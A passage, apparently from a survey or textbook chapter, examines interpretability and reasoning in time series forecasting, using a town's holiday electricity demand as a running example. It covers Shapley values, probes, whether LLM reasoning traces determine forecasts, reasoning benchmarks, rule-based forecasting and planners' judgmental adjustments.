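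When the four models used the control as a covariate and the third variable was hidden, the two estimates differed on average by 0.57 for TabPFN-TS, 0.62 for TiRex-2, 0.77 for Chronos-2 and 0.95 for TimesFM-2.5. Supplying the third variable, including its future values, removes the gap for ordinary regression, but Chronos-2's gap only fell from 0.77 to 0.40, and TiRex-2's grew from 0.62 to 0.77.

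Bai attributes the problem to training on recorded data, where the association predicts the next value. Further training on a few thousand synthetic series with interventions cut the gap by 52 to 61% and raised ordinary forecast error by only 1 to 3%. A numerical model can therefore get closer to causal effects, but it needs training for that purpose.

### Rudin's case against added explanations

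People sometimes try to explain an opaque model by building a simpler model that imitates it. Rudin argues that this is the wrong approach for high-stakes decisions, and that they should use models that are interpretable from the start.

The central argument is that an explanation must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the original model perfectly, nobody would need the original. A user usually can't tell where it is wrong. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten. Even an explanation that makes the same predictions can mislead, since it may use different features. In Rudin's example, a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data, so an explanation could reproduce the predictions using race, and a reader would wrongly conclude that the original used it.

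Rudin also points out that people often have information the model lacks. If an ARIMA equation has no holiday term, an operator who knows about the holiday can see that it is left out and lower the forecast by about 50. A deep network's forecast might already account for the holiday, in which case the same correction would count it twice.

Rudin rejects the usual defence of black boxes, that they are more accurate, for data with meaningful features. In a project to predict failures in New York City's power grid, which Rudin cites, the algorithms' performance on a fixed dataset differed by at most 1%. Larger gains came when the team could interpret the results and so find errors in the data and false assumptions. Rudin proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) reports that Google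 replaced the Environmental Protection Agency's air quality index with a company's proprietary model during California's 2018 wildfires. That model, Rudin writes, rated the air "good" while other models showed dangerous pollution.

Evidence from forecasting only partly supports the accuracy claim. A single readable tree can handle the town's holiday if an analyst codes it as a Sunday, and automatic ARIMA beat TimesFM-3 on series that suited it. But boosted trees won the M5 competition, and few retailers can study tens of thousands of series by hand. Savulescu, Babic and Cohen raise this problem for AI in general, asking what people should do if added explanations don't work and interpretable models don't scale.

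Several philosophers argue that inexact explanations can still be usable. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, argues that science has never demanded strict fidelity. Physicists learn a great deal from the ideal gas law, which treats molecules as if they did not attract each other. Sullivan wants to separate useful idealisations like this from deceptive explanations. Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, defends giving up completeness for intelligibility, as people do when they explain their own actions. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026), in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, argue that approximate explanations can make clinicians who work with AI more accurate.

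These replies weaken the claim that an explanation must be exact to be useful. But people still need to know where an explanation fails, as physicists know at which pressures the gas law breaks down. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) accepts this condition and defends explanations that are presented as approximate and that researchers have tested. For the town, a test would be to switch off the holiday marker and see whether the forecast changes as the explanation implies.

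### Shapley values

The best-known added explanations are scores for each input. SHAP, a method from 2017, computes these scores using Shapley values, a game theory method for dividing a group's payoff among its members. In SHAP, the members are the inputs, and the payoff is the difference between a particular forecast and the model's average forecast.

Suppose a model trained on two years of the town's data uses two features, demand seven days earlier and the holiday marker. It gives these forecasts for the holiday.

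| Features supplied | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Neither | 90 |
| Last week's demand (104) | 108 |
| Holiday marker (1) | 50 |
| Both | 54 |

The effect of a feature depends on the order in which the features arrive. If last week's demand comes first, it raises the forecast by 18, and the holiday then lowers it by 54. If the holiday comes first, it lowers the forecast by 40, and last week's demand then raises it by 4. The Shapley value is the average over both orders:

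$$\phi_{\text{demand}} = \frac{18 + 4}{2} = 11, \qquad \phi_{\text{holiday}} = \frac{-54 - 40}{2} = -47$$

The two values add up to −36, the change from 90 to 54. The operator can now explain this forecast as mostly due to the holiday.

The account leaves a lot out. Another model might always add 11 for a lag of 104 and subtract 47 for a holiday. It would have the same Shapley values here, but would forecast 101 instead of 108 on an ordinary Wednesday. The −47 also doesn't explain why holidays lower demand. Rudin suggests calling such outputs "summaries of predictions", which seems fair.

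Treating the time series' fourteen past values as separate features gives 16,384 subsets to try, so software usually estimates the scores from a sample of them. Most forecasters also can't run with inputs missing, so the software fills the gaps with values from other cases. Replacing Tuesday's 104 with a Sunday's 50, for example, creates a week that never happened.

Jander, van Heeswijk and Mes (2026) argue in *Causal Analysis for Time Series Foundation Models* that changing a whole pattern in a time series makes more sense than changing a single value. They generated series from formulas, changed one parameter at a time while keeping the random noise the same, and compared the forecasts. Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5 both tended to overestimate persistence, or how strongly each value depends on the one before. Both also failed suddenly on series whose trend reverses at regular intervals. An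 operator can use that as a warning about a type of series, but it doesn't explain any single forecast.

### Attention weights and interpretable designs

The attention scores inside a transformer, usually called attention weights, don't show what the network did with the values it attended to. A high weight on last Wednesday doesn't explain this Wednesday's forecast, because the same weight is compatible with a forecast of 104 or of 52. Rudin gives a similar example from an image classifier, whose attention maps for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" looked essentially the same, although the picture showed a dog.

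The Temporal Fusion Transformer adds weights for the variables themselves. As *Temporal Fusion Transformers for Interpretable Multi-horizon Time Series Forecasting* (2019) describes, a small network turns each variable $j$ at time $t$ into a vector $\tilde{\xi}_t^{(j)}$. Another network produces one weight $v_t^{(j)}$ per variable, and the weights sum to 1. The model then passes on the weighted sum:

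$$\tilde{\xi}_t = \sum_j v_t^{(j)}\,\tilde{\xi}_t^{(j)}$$

According to *VAEneu* (2024), the design lets users identify important variables, persistent patterns over time and significant events. This helps them find a variable the model nearly ignores. But a weight of 0.6 on the holiday marker doesn't show whether the marker raised or lowered the forecast, because recurrent and attention layers still process the weighted sum before the model produces the forecast.

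The interpretable version of N-BEATS instead restricts the output. One stack of layers can produce only smooth curves, for the trend, and another can produce only repeating waves, for the seasonality. The forecast is their exact sum. For one hourly series in *N-BEATS* (2019), the first forecast value is 0.972589 − 0.000275 = 0.972314. The unrestricted version also adds two stacks exactly, 0.972964 − 0.001014 = 0.971950, but its stacks have no fixed meaning. The parts are readable because their shapes are restricted, and Oreshkin and colleagues report that this restriction does not considerably reduce accuracy.

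A model of this kind might forecast the town's holiday as 94 for the trend plus 14 for a Wednesday. The operator can see that neither part accounts for the holiday. But how the network computed the two numbers is still as hard to follow as in any deep network, and the "trend" describes a shape in the data without explaining what caused it.

### Inside time series foundation models

Some researchers try to interpret a network's hidden states, the long lists of numbers it computes between input and output. One method is a linear probe, a simple formula fitted after the network is trained to estimate some property of the series from its hidden states. *On the Internal Semantics of Time-Series Foundation Models* (2025) uses probes for seven concepts, including trends and sudden shifts in level. *Exploring Representations and Interventions in Time Series Foundation Models* (Wiliński, Goswami and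 colleagues, 2024) had already altered hidden states to push forecasts towards a trend or a cycle.

A successful probe is weak evidence about how a model forecasts. In *Dynamical Parameters*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied nine foundation models on simulated series where they could change one property, such as the slope of a trend, while holding the rest fixed. In 42 of 63 combinations of model and property, probes recovered the property almost as well as a reference method that was given the form of the series. Yet when the property changed, the median forecast moved by only 0.46 of the amount it should have. Probes recovered the slope of a trend nearly perfectly from eight models, but when the slope changed, the forecasts of three of those models moved in the wrong direction. For TimesFM-3, the probe recovered the slope poorly, at 0.37 of the reference, but the forecasts responded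 almost exactly as they should.

Mavani, Atri and Ji (2026), in *What Does an Observability Foundation Model Know?*, found a similar result with Toto, a model for monitoring data from computer systems. They blended hidden states from series with sudden bursts into those of calm series. This raised the probe's reading of future bursts, as intended, but did not consistently make the forecasts burstier. They concluded that a model does not necessarily use the information a probe can recover from it. In Bai's tests, too, probes could recover the true effect of the control from Chronos-2 and TiRex-2, but the forecasts did not reflect it.

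Removing parts of a network gives more direct evidence. In *Dissecting Chronos*, Mishra (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on a large version of the first Chronos. These extra networks represent a hidden state as a few active features out of thousands. Switching off a single feature made CRPS worse in all 392 tests. The largest effects came from a middle layer where many features respond to sudden jumps in level, which suggests that the model relies heavily on detecting abrupt changes.

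The claim that every feature matters is less convincing. In the largest run, on the last encoder layer, each of 200 removals raised CRPS by about 2.37. Removing up to 200 features together made no further difference. This uniform increase probably comes from the autoencoder's imperfect copy of the hidden state, which replaces the original in every test. The method also left 82.8% of all features without a label. This research has found real dependencies inside the models, but an operator still can't use it to learn why Wednesday's forecast is 108.

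### The argument that a language model explains itself

Unlike the other forecasters, an LLM appears to offer an explanation for its forecast, because its reasoning trace can include a reason why demand on the holiday should resemble a Sunday's. Zhou and colleagues say that this kind of deliberate "slow thinking" improves explainability.

1. Users need an account of each forecast in terms they can understand.
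2. An LLM writes such an account before it gives the number.
3. The account reports what produced the number.
4. So users of an LLM forecaster can know why it made a forecast.

Users do want such accounts, and LLMs do write them. The text can name a cause, which no ARIMA equation does, and the operator can check the claim about the holiday against a calendar. But none of this makes the computation easier to follow. An LLM is a deep network with billions of weights, as opaque as any other, and Savulescu and colleagues write that large general-purpose models are "undoubtedly black boxes". The argument therefore depends on the third premise, which still needs testing.

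There is some reason to believe it. A Shapley value is computed after the forecast and can't affect it, whereas an LLM writes its trace first and processes that text while producing the number. But the fourteen past values are still in the prompt, so the network can also compute a forecast directly from them, with little or no influence from the trace.

Training an LLM to give reasons for its forecasts doesn't settle whether those reasons determine the forecasts. To prepare the first training stage of their model, Time-R1, Zhou and colleagues gave another LLM, DeepSeek-R1, the true future values and an earlier attempt at reasoning, and had it revise the reasoning so that it led to those values. Time-R1 thus learned from reasons fitted to a known answer. In the second stage, the rewards depended on the format and length of the output and on how well the predicted numbers matched the real ones,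 but not on whether the written reasons had determined the predictions.

If the reasoning in a trace leads to 52 and the forecast is 104, the operator will notice. It is harder to detect a case where the trace and the forecast both give 52, but the network would have produced 52 whatever the trace contained. To find such cases, researchers have to change the trace and see whether the forecast changes too.

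## What it means to reason about a time series

To test whether a trace determines a forecast, researchers first need to define what makes the text in it reasoning. They have proposed several definitions, some based on what a system writes and others on the kind of question it answers. These definitions conflict even in simple cases, such as a model that forecasts 52 for the town's holiday without writing anything first.

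### Definitions in use

Chang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Reasoning and Agentic Systems in Time Series*, count a method as time series reasoning if the data shape an explicit reasoning procedure, such as a written trace or a series of calls to software tools. They exclude methods that only feed the numbers into a black-box predictor. They then sort methods by the structure of the trace. A linear chain follows one sequence of steps, while branch-structured reasoning compares several hypotheses or revises earlier ones.

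The survey also has a category called direct reasoning, which fits the definition badly because it has no trace. Chang and colleagues say the reasoning may be hidden inside the model's parameters, but the same could be true of PatchTST. They exclude PatchTST because their survey covers only work that involves LLMs or some reasoning mechanism. The survey therefore counts an LLM that answers immediately as reasoning, but not a numerical network that gives the same answer.

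*Achieving Time Series Reasoning Requires Rethinking Model Design, Tasks Formulation, and Evaluation* (Kong, Yang and colleagues, 2025) defines time series reasoning as the ability of a multimodal LLM, one that accepts other data as well as text, to interpret time series with "human-like logic". It lists eight types, shown here with examples from the town.

| Type | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
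| Deductive | Applies a general rule to a case | Holidays close workplaces, so demand will fall on Wednesday |
| Inductive | Infers a rule from cases | Demand fell on both weekends, so there is a weekly cycle |
| Analogical | Carries over a similarity | A holiday resembles a Sunday, so use 52 |
| Etiological | Explains what produced a pattern | Demand falls at weekends because offices close |
| Causal | Measures the effect of a cause | Closing the offices lowers demand by 40 |
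| Counterfactual | Works out what would happen otherwise | Without the holiday, Wednesday would reach 108 |
| Mathematical | Calculates or proves | Weekday demand grew by 4% |
| Abductive | Finds the likeliest explanation from incomplete evidence | An unexplained dip was probably a power cut |

The holiday forecast uses both deduction and analogy, so the types overlap. They also describe questions better than how a system answers them. For example, Kong and colleagues' example of induction is concluding that sales are seasonal because they spike every December, which automatic ARIMA software can do with a statistical test. In *Toward Reasoning-Centric Time-Series Analysis*, Wang and colleagues give a different list of seven types, arranged in three levels. They put ordinary forecasting from numbers and fixed covariates on the lowest level, as "relational" and "quantitative" reasoning. By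 that standard, the LightGBM models that won the M5 competition were reasoning.

### A trace between history and forecast

In the formulation from Ahamed and colleagues, the system first draws a written trace $R$ and then a forecast. With $E$ for the events that a search has found, and $X_H$ and $X_F$ for history and future as before, the two steps are:

$$R \sim P(R \mid X_H, E), \qquad X_F \sim P(X_F \mid R, X_H)$$

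Adding up over all the traces the system might write gives the full forecast distribution:

$$P(X_F \mid X_H, E) = \sum_R P(X_F \mid R, X_H)\,P(R \mid X_H, E)$$

Suppose the system reads the notice about Wednesday and writes "demand will resemble a Sunday" with probability 0.8 and "the holiday will make no difference" with probability 0.2. If the first trace always leads to 52 and the second to 104, the distribution puts 80% on 52 and 20% on 104, with a mean of 62.4. Nearly all the uncertainty about Wednesday comes from uncertainty about which trace the system will write.

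The second step leaves out $E$, so the notice can affect the forecast only through the trace. Chang and colleagues' formula for a linear chain has no such restriction. With $C$ for the instructions and context, $K$ for other available knowledge, and $z_1, \dots, z_k$ for the steps of a trace $Z$, it is

$$P(X_F, Z \mid X_H, C, K) = P(X_F \mid Z, X_H, C, K)\prod_{i=1}^{k} P(z_i \mid z_{<i}, X_H, C, K)$$

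This is the chain rule of probability, which holds for any text that comes before an answer, even if the text is irrelevant, so it can't show that the text contributed anything. A chatbot with the notice in its prompt fits this formula but not the one from Ahamed and colleagues, because it can still read the notice while it writes the numbers. Even their stricter formula lets the forecast depend directly on the history, and not only through the trace.

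### The argument that pattern recognition is not enough

Wang and colleagues argue that forecasting should become a reasoning task. Their case, which other researchers also make in parts, runs roughly as follows.

1. Most forecasters map the history to the future in one pass, with no intermediate reasoning steps.
2. Real series depend on causes outside the history, such as policies, weather and human decisions.
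3. A one-pass map cannot use those causes.
4. So good forecasting needs explicit reasoning.

The first premise is broadly right. Although TimesFM-2.5 runs repeatedly, feeding its own predictions back in as history, it produces only more numbers and no conclusion that anyone could check.

The second premise holds for the town and for Wang and colleagues' example of carbon prices, which change when a government tightens its cap on emissions. It matters less for other series. The simulated chaotic systems on which simple copying did well follow fixed equations, and nothing outside the systems affects them.

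The third premise is false as stated. A holiday marker is an outside cause, and a one-pass model can use it if its training data contain enough holidays. TimesFM-3 uses promotion schedules in the same way. Wang and colleagues make a better point when they criticise existing causal methods for assuming a "closed system", in which every relevant variable has been identified and measured in advance. A numerical model can use promotions if the dataset has a column for them, but few datasets have a column for port strikes or burst water mains.

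With this weaker premise, the argument shows that a forecaster needs a way to take in causes that nobody listed beforehand. Text is an obvious way, but an LLM could read the notice and answer 52 immediately, without writing out any steps. The conclusion also requires the premise that getting from the notice to the number takes more steps than the model can carry out in one pass.

A single pass through a network can perform several steps, since each layer works on the results of the layer before. An early layer could detect that Wednesday is a holiday, and a later one could retrieve last Sunday's value. But the number of layers is fixed, which limits how many steps a pass can perform in sequence. A network that writes out its intermediate results can get around this limit by reading them and continuing from there. Whether the limit matters in forecasting depends on what networks can do without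 writing.

### Experiments on implicit reasoning

In implicit reasoning, a network combines learned rules internally without writing any steps. The idea comes from work on language models. For example, a model might learn from separate sentences that John's friend is Jane and that Jane is from New York, and then have to answer where John's friend is from.

Potosnak, Challu and colleagues (2024) built a version of this test for numbers in *Implicit Reasoning in Deep Time Series Forecasting*. They generated 30 straight-line trends and 30 sine waves and trained 13 kinds of neural forecaster on them. They then tested the models on all 900 pairings of a trend with a wave, none of which the models had seen. For comparison, they also trained each kind of model directly on the paired series. The table gives the average absolute errors for four of the 13 kinds. NHITS is a network that adds up forecasts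 made at several time scales.

| Model | Sums, trained on the parts | Sums, trained on sums | Products, trained on the parts | Products, trained on products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLinear | 0.689 | 0.743 | 10.522 | 8.792 |
| NHITS | 1.427 | 0.216 | 2.065 | 1.194 |
| PatchTST | 1.717 | 0.435 | 3.497 | 1.600 |
| Temporal Fusion Transformer | 1.024 | 0.709 | 13.395 | 5.121 |

DLinear forecast the sums about as well without training on any sums as it did after training on them. Potosnak and colleagues take this, together with the results for NHITS and PatchTST, as a sign of reasoning beyond memorisation. For DLinear, a simpler explanation is that its forecast is a weighted sum of past values, so its forecast of a sum equals the sum of its forecasts.

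Suppose the town's Monday demand consists of a constant 90 plus a growing part, which was 10 in week 1 and 14 in week 2. Forecasting week 3 by doubling week 2's value and subtracting week 1's gives 90 for the constant part and 18 for the growing part, or 108 in total. Applying the same rule to the weekly totals, 100 and 104, also gives 108. DLinear's arithmetic lets it add patterns, but its error is large when the patterns multiply.

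NHITS and PatchTST have no such guarantee, so their results are better evidence about learning. Something they had learned carried over, but their errors on sums were still four to seven times as high as after direct training, and their errors on products were about twice as high.

A forecaster can have a low average error without having combined anything. Of the eight models in the main comparison, the Temporal Fusion Transformer had the second-lowest error on sums, yet its forecast was a straight line through the waves.

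The first version of TimesFM did better than all the newly trained models on sums and products, with errors of 0.475 and 0.355. But its pretraining data included synthetic series, which may have contained such combinations.

In a larger study, *Investigating Compositional Reasoning in Time Series Foundation Models*, Potosnak, Challu and colleagues (2025) define compositional reasoning as combining patterns learned from simpler tasks to forecast more complex patterns not seen before. They broke each series down into sine and cosine waves of different frequencies, trained models on the strongest waves separately, and tested them on forecasting the original series. They used one synthetic dataset and five real ones, including electricity use, solar power and road traffic.

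A patch-based transformer built on T5, a language model architecture, did best. Its error after training only on the waves was 1.6 to 2.9 times its error after training on the series themselves. On electricity, for example, the errors were 0.239 and 0.103. DLinear's error on electricity was also 0.103 after training on the series, but 0.820 after training only on the waves. A linear model that forecast every wave exactly would also forecast their sum exactly, so DLinear had probably not learned to forecast the separate waves well.

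The researchers also counted how many of a series' strongest waves they had to add together to match a model's accuracy. To show any evidence of composition, a model had to beat the sum of the two strongest waves, and seven of 16 models did. On average, the T5 model beat sums of up to about 12 waves, compared with 64 after ordinary training. Smaller versions of T5 composed better than larger ones, although the larger ones were better at ordinary forecasting.

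So some networks can combine known patterns in one pass, but with a considerable loss of accuracy. This task is still easier than the holiday problem. The researchers chose stable, strongly periodic series, and the networks only had to add waves that were all present in the history, without bringing in an outside fact.

*TimeThink* (2026), which proposes a training method for explicit reasoning, notes that earlier models trained to write out their reasoning can also struggle when a question requires them to combine several temporal patterns.

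### Three hard cases

Suppose two models both forecast 108, 108, 52, 108, 108, 64 and 54 for week 3, but only one writes out steps first. Ahamed and colleagues would call only that model's forecast reasoning-aware. Chang and colleagues would call both forecasts reasoning if both models are LLMs. If the two models gave identical forecasts for every possible history and notice, writing the steps would add nothing to accuracy, though an operator might still find them useful. Agreement on week 3 alone shows very little, because the models could reach 52 in quite different ways.

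Suppose the forecaster is a lookup table of past holidays, and it gives 52 because it contains the entry "for a public holiday on a weekday, use last Sunday's value". Nobody would want to call this reasoning, but a written trace doesn't rule out such a table, which could store a well-written paragraph with each entry and print it before the number. A better test is a case the table has no entry for, such as a holiday during a heatwave or one on which the factories stay open. A complete table for ten conditions that can each be present or absent needs 1,024 entries, while a forecaster with ten rules and a way of combining them doesn't need to store each case separately.

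The last case is an event with no precedent. The town's largest factory, which uses 30 units on weekdays and none at weekends, announces that it will close permanently on Wednesday. Leaving the holiday aside, a forecaster can subtract 30 from 108 to forecast 78 for the rest of the working week, and leave the weekend at 64 and 54. The history contains no factory closure, but the rule that a closed factory uses no power is familiar. A forecaster can usually break an unprecedented event down this way into parts that have occurred before. The actual figure might still be 85, perhaps because the former workers are at home with the heating on. The accuracy of a single forecast therefore doesn't show whether the forecaster reasoned.

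### Criteria based on behaviour

These cases suggest judging a forecaster by whether its forecasts change correctly when a premise changes, and whether it can combine rules it knows in situations it hasn't seen. Researchers can test both without access to the network's internals.

| Change to the notice or the history | Correct response |
|---|---|
| The holiday moves to Thursday | The drop moves to Thursday |
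| The factories stay open | The drop gets smaller |
| The notice also names the mayor | No change |
| Sunday demand is growing by 2 a week | The holiday forecast rises from 52 to 54 |

A regression with a holiday marker passes the first of these tests if it has learned the effect from enough holidays, and it can pass the last one too. It fails the second because the marker is 1 whether or not the factories are open. So the tests show how wide a range of changes a forecaster can handle, which is probably more useful than a neat division between forecasters that reason and those that don't. They apply equally whether or not a model produces text.

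*TimeOmni-o1* (2026), which joins an LLM to a time series foundation model, includes a simple test of this kind. Replacing the correct description of an event with other text made CRPS worse, so the forecasts depended on the description's content. A stronger test would also check that the forecast moves in the right direction and by a sensible amount. Neither test shows whether the information passed through the written trace.

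### The first tests of understanding

Most studies test understanding by asking questions about a series rather than by changing the premises of a forecast. Merrill, Tan and colleagues (2024) established this approach in *Language Models Still Struggle to Zero-shot Reason about Time Series*. They had GPT-4 invent about 8,700 scenarios, each with a caption and a short program that generated a matching series. They then tested three abilities.

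- Etiological reasoning: given a series $x$ and instructions $C$, the model should find the true description of its origin more probable than a false one, $P(D^+ \mid x, C) > P(D^- \mid x, C)$.
- Question answering: the series should make the correct answer far more probable than the question does alone, $P(A^+ \mid x, Q) \gg P(A^+ \mid Q)$.
- Context-aided forecasting: a relevant description should make the actual future more probable than the history does alone.

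GPT-4 chose the correct origin of a time series from four options 33.5% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing and 66.1% for data scientists. Giving GPT-4 descriptions of the future hardly improved its forecasts.

GPT-4 scored 92.3% on questions about a single time series and 92.6% on the same questions without the series, so it could usually find the answer from the wording and general knowledge. Merrill and colleagues then used GPT-4 to write questions about the differences between two series, and removed those that GPT-3.5 could answer without seeing either. GPT-4's score fell to 52.7%, but it still scored 51.3% without the series, perhaps because it had written the questions. Any benchmark of this kind should also test models without the series.

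Part of the failure on origins came from the input format. Chow, Gardiner and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Time-Series Reasoning with LLMs*, separate three steps: perceiving the features of a series, selecting those that matter in context, and drawing a conclusion. They repeated the test with GPT-4o, changing only the format of the series. It scored 32.2% with the number format that Merrill and colleagues used, 44.1% with plain numbers separated by commas, and 60.9% with a large plot, close to the human score. A wrong answer about a series may therefore mean that the model never perceived the pattern.

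### The benchmarks of 2026

Three newer benchmarks cover more tasks. Their main results are for models from 2024 and 2025, so current models would probably score higher. The comparisons between tasks are more informative than the absolute scores.

*TSRBench* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) contains 4,125 problems from 14 domains, divided into perception, reasoning, prediction and decision-making. The best model, GPT-5 given both numbers and plots, answered 55.6% correctly. It scored 93.3% on identifying the event that best explains a change in a series, but only 37.8% on forecasting, where it had to choose between possible futures.

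*TemporalBench* (Weng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) has 2,775 tasks on retail, hospital, energy and physical data. A model has to describe the history, forecast without context, explain the history in context, or forecast given a coming event. On the retail data, GPT-4o by itself correctly answered 63.6% of the questions about the history alone, but only 2.9% of those that needed context. Four systems that built GPT-4o into a larger workflow scored between 3.4% and 13.6% on the contextual questions. Event descriptions didn't reliably improve forecasts either, and on the retail data all five systems had higher errors with them than without them.

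Scores as low as 2.9% on multiple-choice questions are well below what guessing would normally produce. The benchmark uses statistical rules to set its correct answers, such as how large a change must be to count. The models may have read the series reasonably well but applied different thresholds from the benchmark's.

The largest of the three is TSCognition, built from 15 public sources for *From Recognition to Understanding* (Qiu, Tong and colleagues, 2026). Its 41,086 questions test whether models can decode patterns, ground them in context, infer relations, extrapolate and choose actions. On the test questions that resembled the training data, GPT-5.1 scored 57.4% on extrapolation and between 68% and 75% on each of the other four tasks.

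Qiu and colleagues' own model, TSAlign, did better on all five, with scores from 77.9% to 91.7%. It writes no steps. It converts the series into a form that an LLM can process, scores each answer option, and picks the highest. The researchers describe its reasoning as a latent state $z$:

$$P(a \mid X, q) = \int P(a \mid z, q)\,P(z \mid X, q)\,dz$$

This resembles Ahamed and colleagues' factorisation, except that nobody can read $z$. If high scores on a reasoning benchmark are evidence of reasoning, written steps aren't necessary for it. But TSAlign had trained on 32,869 questions from the same benchmark, and GPT-5.1 had not. Such training can teach a model how the question writers phrase their correct answers, so Merrill and colleagues' check of how models score without the series matters here too.

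### Do good forecasters also understand the series?

Judging by these benchmarks, skill at forecasting is largely separate from skill at answering questions. Yu and colleagues ranked models by their scores and found that those ranking high on perception, reasoning or decision-making tended to rank high on all three, but prediction rankings were only weakly related to the rest. Larger LLMs were better at reasoning, with a rank correlation of 0.98 between size and score, but for prediction the correlation was −0.24, too weak to distinguish from zero. On the forecasting questions, Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, scored 50.7%, while GPT-5 scored at most 38.8%. The small model probably doesn't understand time series better, so these questions may not measure forecasting ability well.

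TemporalBench avoids that problem by having models write numerical forecasts. On retail data without context, GPT-4o alone had an average error of 0.12, and the same model inside a framework called CAMEL had 0.13. On multiple-choice questions about the same future, such as whether the trend would change, GPT-4o alone was right 52.3% of the time and the CAMEL version 0.8%. The doubt about thresholds applies here too, but two systems with nearly equal forecast errors still gave very different answers about the same future.

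Ahamed and colleagues, by contrast, report in *TFRBench* that models whose reasoning scored higher also had lower MASE. The results may differ because *TFRBench* rates the reasons a model gives for a particular forecast, while the other benchmarks ask separate questions, often about other series. Knowing that offices will close on Wednesday helps a model forecast that day, but skill at answering questions about time series may not.

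## Domain knowledge from rules, expert judgement and text

Domain knowledge is what people know about the process behind a series beyond its past values, such as the fact that offices close on holidays. Long before LLMs existed, forecasters combined such knowledge with past data by writing it into rules, adjusting statistical forecasts by hand, or building equations that describe how the process works. An LLM can take in the same knowledge as ordinary text, and the record of the older methods shows when such knowledge tends to help.

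### Rule-based forecasting

By the 1980s, forecasting researchers had found that no single formula did best on all series, and that a plain average of several formulas was hard to beat. Collopy and Armstrong (1992), in *Rule-Based Forecasting*, tried to improve on this average by adapting the weights to each series. They recorded five forecasting experts thinking aloud while working on six series, and developed most of their rules from the recordings. The final system had 99 rules, most of which changed a weight or a setting if the series had a certain feature.

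The rules combine four simple methods. A random walk repeats the last value, so its trend is zero. Linear regression fits a straight line through the whole history, and two versions of exponential smoothing estimate the recent trend. Eighteen features describe the series. Software calculates some of them, such as whether the long-run trend is statistically significant, and an analyst supplies the rest.

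The analyst's most important contribution is the "causal force", the net direction in which outside factors should push the series. *Rule-Based Forecasting* (Armstrong, Adya and Collopy, 2001), a later chapter on the method, gives an example of each type of causal force.

| Causal force | Expected direction | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Growth | Up | Unit sales of computers |
| Decay | Down | Cost of producing a computer |
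| Opposing | Against the past trend | Stock levels relative to sales |
| Regressing | Towards a mean | An athlete's batting average |
| Supporting | With the past trend | Property prices |
| Unknown | None | Exchange rates |

Suppose the town's yearly demand has grown by exactly 4 units a year for fifteen years. The rules start by weighting the trend estimates at 0% for the random walk, 20% for the regression and 40% for each of the two smoothing methods. The regression and both smoothing methods give a trend of +4, so the combined estimate is the same. But an expert knows that residents have started insulating their homes and that young people are moving away, and codes the causal force as decay.

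Rule 41 now applies. When the long-run and recent trends agree with each other but not with the causal force, it moves 15 percentage points of weight to the random walk. The estimated trend becomes

$$0.15 \times 0 + 0.85 \times 4 = 3.4$$

Two further rules shrink the long-range trend by 10% for each year after the first, because the force contradicts both trends. The growth estimate for the sixth year is therefore $3.4 \times 0.9^5 = 2.0$. If the expert had coded the force as growth, the estimate would still be 4. The expert's coding halves the estimate, but it doesn't make the system predict a fall. The expert gives only the direction of the force, and the rules fix how much to reduce the trend.

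Collopy and Armstrong tested the system on 90 yearly series from the first Makridakis competition. One year ahead, its median error was 3.0%, compared with 3.5% for the plain average. Six years ahead, its median error was 11.9%, compared with 20.7% for the plain average.

The system's advantage depended on knowing the causal forces. Across all 126 series in the study, including those used to develop the rules, its error was 23% lower than the plain average's when the forces were known, and no lower when they were unknown. Armstrong and colleagues also had two people code the causal forces independently. On the 79 series where the two agreed on a clear force, leaving the forces out would have raised the six-year error by about 17%. On 25 others they disagreed, and using the forces made the error slightly higher.

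Forecasters who know the direction of the causal force can also tell when to ignore a trend. Ordinary trend smoothing had about half the error of the random walk on series whose trends agreed with the causal force, but 10% more error than the random walk on the 20 series whose trends conflicted with it.

Some of the improvement didn't require any domain knowledge. Gardner (1999), in *Rule-Based Forecasting vs. Damped-Trend Exponential Smoothing*, applied a single formula, exponential smoothing with a trend that gradually fades, to the same 90 series. Its error was slightly lower than that of the 99 rules one year ahead (2.8%) but higher six years ahead (14.8%). Knowledge of slow forces would plausibly matter more over six years than over one. The test is still weak evidence about real expertise, because Collopy and Armstrong coded the forces themselves, sometimes from titles as vague as "Company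 Data".

### Experts who adjust statistical forecasts

Companies often use expert knowledge more directly, by having planners adjust some of the product forecasts that software produces when they know about a promotion or a lost customer. In *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four companies and found that adjustments improved accuracy on average in three of them. Larger adjustments tended to help more, while small ones often reduced accuracy. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones.

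*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), an earlier working paper from the same team, gives more detailed figures for 1,536 products. The products came from makers of pharmaceuticals, food and household goods, who forecast monthly, and from a retailer, which forecast weekly. The manufacturers' planners changed 61 to 92% of forecasts, and the retailer's changed 8 to 14%. The table shows the average percentage error of the forecasts the planners changed, after the researchers trimmed the most extreme values.

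| Adjustment | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, downward | 46.9% | 26.6% |
| Manufacturers, upward | 29.1% | 39.6% |
| Retailer, downward | 40.9% | 28.5% |
| Retailer, upward | 32.1% | 64.9% |

Percentage errors exaggerate this contrast somewhat. A forecast that is too low can miss by at most 100% of actual sales, but one that is too high can miss by any amount. Extreme values barely affect the median error. The manufacturers' upward adjustments reduced it slightly, from 20.2% to 17.6%, but the retailer's still doubled it, from 21.2% to 43.2%.

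Arithmetic helps to explain why size matters. Suppose an event will change demand by $E$, a planner changes the forecast by $A$, and the statistical forecast is otherwise correct. The error goes from $|E|$ to $|E - A|$, so the adjustment helps only if $A$ has the same sign as $E$ and is less than twice as large. The town's holiday lowers demand from 108 to 55, so any forecast between 2 and 108 is better than the unadjusted 108. If an event will lower demand by only 3, only a cut between 0 and 6 helps, and if there is no event, any adjustment makes the forecast worse.

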